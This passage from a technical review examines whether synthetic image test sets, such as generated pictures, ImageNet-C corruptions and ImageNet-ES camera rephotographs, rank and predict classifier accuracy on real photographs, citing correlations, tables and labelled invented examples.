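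*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a way to match generated images to real photographs so that their content is nearly the same. Several generators recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A classifier built on V-JEPA, a vision network from Meta, could still tell most of the recreated pictures from the originals, so the remaining differences don't depend on the generators producing easier scenes.

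The same researchers then built a deliberately bad classifier by training it on correctly labelled generated pictures and wrongly labelled real ones. It did poorly on real photographs, but testing it only on generated pictures would not have revealed this. They conclude that for ordinary classifiers and modern generators, error on generated pictures at least roughly indicates the size of the error on real ones. Eight animal classes are a narrow basis for that conclusion, although the stable rankings in the CIFAR-style test also support it.

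Newer generators generally follow prompts better, but their images aren't necessarily better substitutes for photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, none of the generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced better images for training classifiers to recognise real objects. A test set made with a newer generator may have fewer malformed teapots but also fewer kinds of teapot.

FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image make it easier to test the dependence on CLIP because, as Khan and colleagues describe them, they use large vision-language models instead of CLIP to read the prompt. None of the 17 classifiers Khan and colleagues tested is a zero-shot CLIP model, so their results don't settle the question. An informative experiment would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Qwen-Image the same ImageNet prompts, have people check the pictures, and compare CLIP's lead over ordinary classifiers on each set, without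 selecting pictures because classifiers fail on them. If the lead shrank on Qwen-Image's pictures, the text network would be a likely cause. If it stayed the same, shared web data could still explain the lead, because Qwen-Image presumably learned from web pictures as well.

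## Do results on synthetic shifts hold for real photographs?

Generated pictures are a useful test only if classifiers that do well on them also tend to do well on real photographs taken in comparable conditions. Pictures can show their objects clearly, carry the right labels and contain no trace of the generator without meeting this condition. Researchers check it by running the same models on synthetic and real images, but they have done so mostly for programmed corruptions and much less for rendered or generated sets.

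### The 2020 comparison

In the study that introduced effective robustness, Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions to see whether results on synthetic shifts hold for real photographs. The models included the ordinary networks that set the trend line, 86 with training or design features meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks. The natural conditions used unmodified pictures, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames.

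The group compared effective robustness instead of raw scores to keep ordinary accuracy out of the comparison. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. The other natural sets led to similar conclusions. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but networks trained on them gained little on the natural sets.

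The correlation may be low partly because the gains on ImageNetV2 were so small. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, the largest gain the paper mentions is 2.1 points, and a score on 10,000 pictures is uncertain by about half a point. ImageNetV2 also contains ordinary photographs, and there is no obvious reason why a network that is robust to blur should do better on them.

ImageNet-R was an exception even in 2020. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 11.2 points above the line on its paintings, toys and cartoons, and one adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above it. So training on altered photographs can help with some natural shifts. The study predates CLIP, and the larger gains since then have come mainly from web-scale training data.

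### Real and simulated weather

A better test of corruptions uses photographs with real fog, snow or darkness. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested about two dozen semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. The networks had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in typical weather. The group tested them on Cityscapes pictures with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions applied at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

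| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation between the networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the averaged corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. But they correlated raw scores, so part of the 0.759 correlation probably arises because better networks do better everywhere. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the 0.24 from 2020.

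The low figure for fog fits the objection of Kar and colleagues that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, which varies a lot in a street scene. Agnihotri and colleagues left depth-based corruptions to future work, so their study does not show that these would do better. With about 25 networks, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value from roughly zero to 0.65. The brightness result is less surprising, because that corruption lightens a picture, whereas night darkens it.

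### Photographing ImageNet again

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, made ImageNet-ES, a counterpart to ImageNet-C captured with a real camera. They displayed 2,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories on a screen in a darkened room and photographed the screen about 202,000 times. They switched the ceiling lamps on and off and varied the shutter speed, the aperture and the ISO, which sets the sensor's sensitivity. As with a programmed corruption, the object and composition stay the same, but the degradation comes from real light and a real sensor.

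They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a small set of ImageNet photographs with different kinds of augmentation. In two of the runs below, camera photographs replaced half of the training pictures.

| Variation in the training pictures | ImageNet, % | ImageNet-C, % | ImageNet-ES, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
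| The same, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with camera photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by 1.3 points on ImageNet-ES. The loss could be noise, because the test photographs come from only 1,000 originals, but there is clearly no gain. These methods also did not help ResNet-50 on ImageNet-D. Training on camera photographs added 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but only 0.8 on ImageNet-C.

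Another comparison in the paper suggests the opposite. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for a plain one. However, Baek and colleagues list the augmented model as also trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, so the extra data may explain the gain.

Camera settings had a larger effect than any of these training methods. The plain ResNet-50 got 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting. A synthetic set may therefore agree with real photographs taken at one exposure and disagree with those taken at another.

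Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen leaves out the way light falls on solid objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a second version, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), this version uses printed pictures under six lighting conditions, while the original used a screen under two. Prints reflect light as real objects do, but they are still flat.

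### Predicting camera results from corruptions

Results on corrupted images can be useful for judging performance on camera photographs, even if training on corruptions does not help. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers, from AlexNet to DINOv3, on both versions of ImageNet-ES and on pictures with nine corruptions at two severities. They then tried to predict each model's accuracy on camera photographs taken in milder conditions, defined as those where the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. For each model family, they fitted the prediction rule on other families, so it used no camera results from the family being predicted.

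Predictions based on ordinary accuracy alone were off by an average of 4.87 points for the screen photographs and 6.62 for the prints. Adding each model's results on the corrupted pictures reduced these errors to 2.69 and 3.03 points. The corruption results therefore improved predictions for real photographs here, unlike in the 2020 comparison with ImageNetV2, probably because photographing a picture again adds noise, blur and bad exposure, whereas ImageNetV2 contains different photographs. The added results included the models' confidence as well as their accuracy, so the improvement can't be attributed to accuracy under corruption alone.

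Wei and colleagues also tried to predict which individual pictures a model would misclassify. For each picture that the model classified correctly, they averaged the probability it gave to the correct category over the 18 corrupted copies. They then checked how many of the failures in the mild conditions came from the 20% of pictures with the lowest averages.

| Way of choosing the 20% | Failures found, screen, % | Failures found, prints, % |
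|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 20 |
| Lowest confidence on the original picture | 58 | 36 |
| Lowest average over 18 changes of geometry or brightness | 60 | 37 |
| Lowest average over 18 corruptions | 67 | 45 |

Giving each picture the score of another picture in the same category reduced the ranking to only slightly better than chance. The corruptions therefore identify fragile pictures and not just difficult categories. The method's ranking was close to random on the most extreme print conditions. Some of those prints may be unrecognisable, and the group has not yet had people check them.

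### The average drop and the order of models

A synthetic test set can show a similar drop in accuracy to real photographs and still rank the models in the wrong order. This invented example compares four classifiers on one test set with real fog and two with synthetic fog.

| Accuracy, % (invented) | Clear photographs | Real fog | Thick synthetic fog | Thin synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93 | 70 | 60 | 88 |
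| Model B | 91 | 65 | 70 | 84 |
| Model C | 89 | 60 | 55 | 81 |
| Model D | 87 | 55 | 65 | 77 |
| Average | 90 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 82.5 |

The thick fog exactly reproduces the average drop of 27.5 points, but it puts only three of the six pairs of models in the same order as real fog does, no better than guessing. The thin fog lowers accuracy by only 7.5 points but orders all six pairs correctly. *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) calls the share of matching pairs the Synthetic Ranking Agreement. It warns that including many variants of one method can distort this figure, because misjudging that method produces many wrong pairs.

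*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) reports several measures side by side, and they give different results here. The thick fog has the lower mean absolute error (the average gap between a model's two scores), at 7.5 points compared with 20 for the thin fog. But its correlation with the real scores is 0, while the thin fog's is above 0.99. The paper treats preserving the order of the models as the minimum requirement for a synthetic benchmark.

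A synthetic test can predict the real order of the models perfectly and still be uninformative. In the example, accuracy on the clear photographs already ranks the models A, B, C, D, so the thin fog doesn't help in choosing between them. A synthetic test is worth running only if it predicts the real order better than ordinary accuracy does.

### The same models on generated and real pictures

Few studies have ranked the same models on both generated pictures and matching photographs. The ranking hardly changed in the CIFAR-style test by Khan and colleagues. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) also compared classifiers on real and generated CIFAR-10 pictures, and concluded that training settings chosen on generated pictures can carry over to real ones. Both results are encouraging, but they cover only ten classes and mostly ordinary scenes.

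*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a worse outcome for drone photographs. It tested four object detectors, networks that both locate and name objects, on real and synthetic pictures of the same eight categories. All four scored higher on the synthetic pictures, but by very different amounts. Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real pictures, with 20.5 out of 100, and last on the synthetic ones, with 26.4. Four models are too few to say how often such reversals happen.

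The ranking of networks can also reverse when the test pictures come from the same generator as the training pictures. For the 13 networks in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, the rank correlation between accuracy on real photographs and accuracy on pictures from the network's own training generator is about −0.77. The network trained on SDXL Turbo pictures has the highest accuracy on its own generator's pictures, 99.2%, but gets 10.3% on real photographs. Each network was tested on different synthetic pictures, so this isn't evidence against a shared benchmark, but it is a reason not to choose a training generator by accuracy on its own pictures.

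### What each use requires

Someone choosing between classifiers needs a synthetic test set to rank them correctly, but doesn't need it to predict the size of the accuracy drop. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023), which deals with models trained on synthetic data, shows that preserving the ranking is a weaker requirement than matching real performance, and that it can be met even when the synthetic and real data differ. But the final choice is usually between nearly equal models, and the best two can swap places even when the correlation across a wide range of models is high.

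A small set of real photographs can settle the choice between two models if their accuracies differ enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model is five points more accurate and that exactly one of the two is right on 15% of the photographs. The standard error of the measured difference is then about 3 points with 150 photographs and about 1.6 points with 600.

Synthetic images can reveal a real weakness even if neither the average drop nor the order matches the results on real photographs, as long as the particular failure happens again in front of a camera. It did for most of the scenes that Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt in a real room. Identifying a false alarm takes only a few photographs. A lack of failures on synthetic images is much weaker evidence about real photographs. The ResNet-50 that Dünkel and colleagues tested coped well with generated snow but did much worse on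 photographs of real snow.

Estimating accuracy in use is the most demanding case, because the score itself has to be right. Real results for some of the models make this easier. In the fog example, suppose models A and D have been tested on real fog and B and C have not. A straight line through the scores of A and D on thin and real fog predicts 64.5% for B and 60.5% for C, within half a point of their real scores. The same calculation with thick fog predicts 40% for B, whose real score is 65%.

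Wei and colleagues made similar predictions using real results from other models, and their errors of about 3 points are probably small enough for many purposes. But they fitted these predictions only for the mild conditions, which made up 51 of the 162 print conditions.
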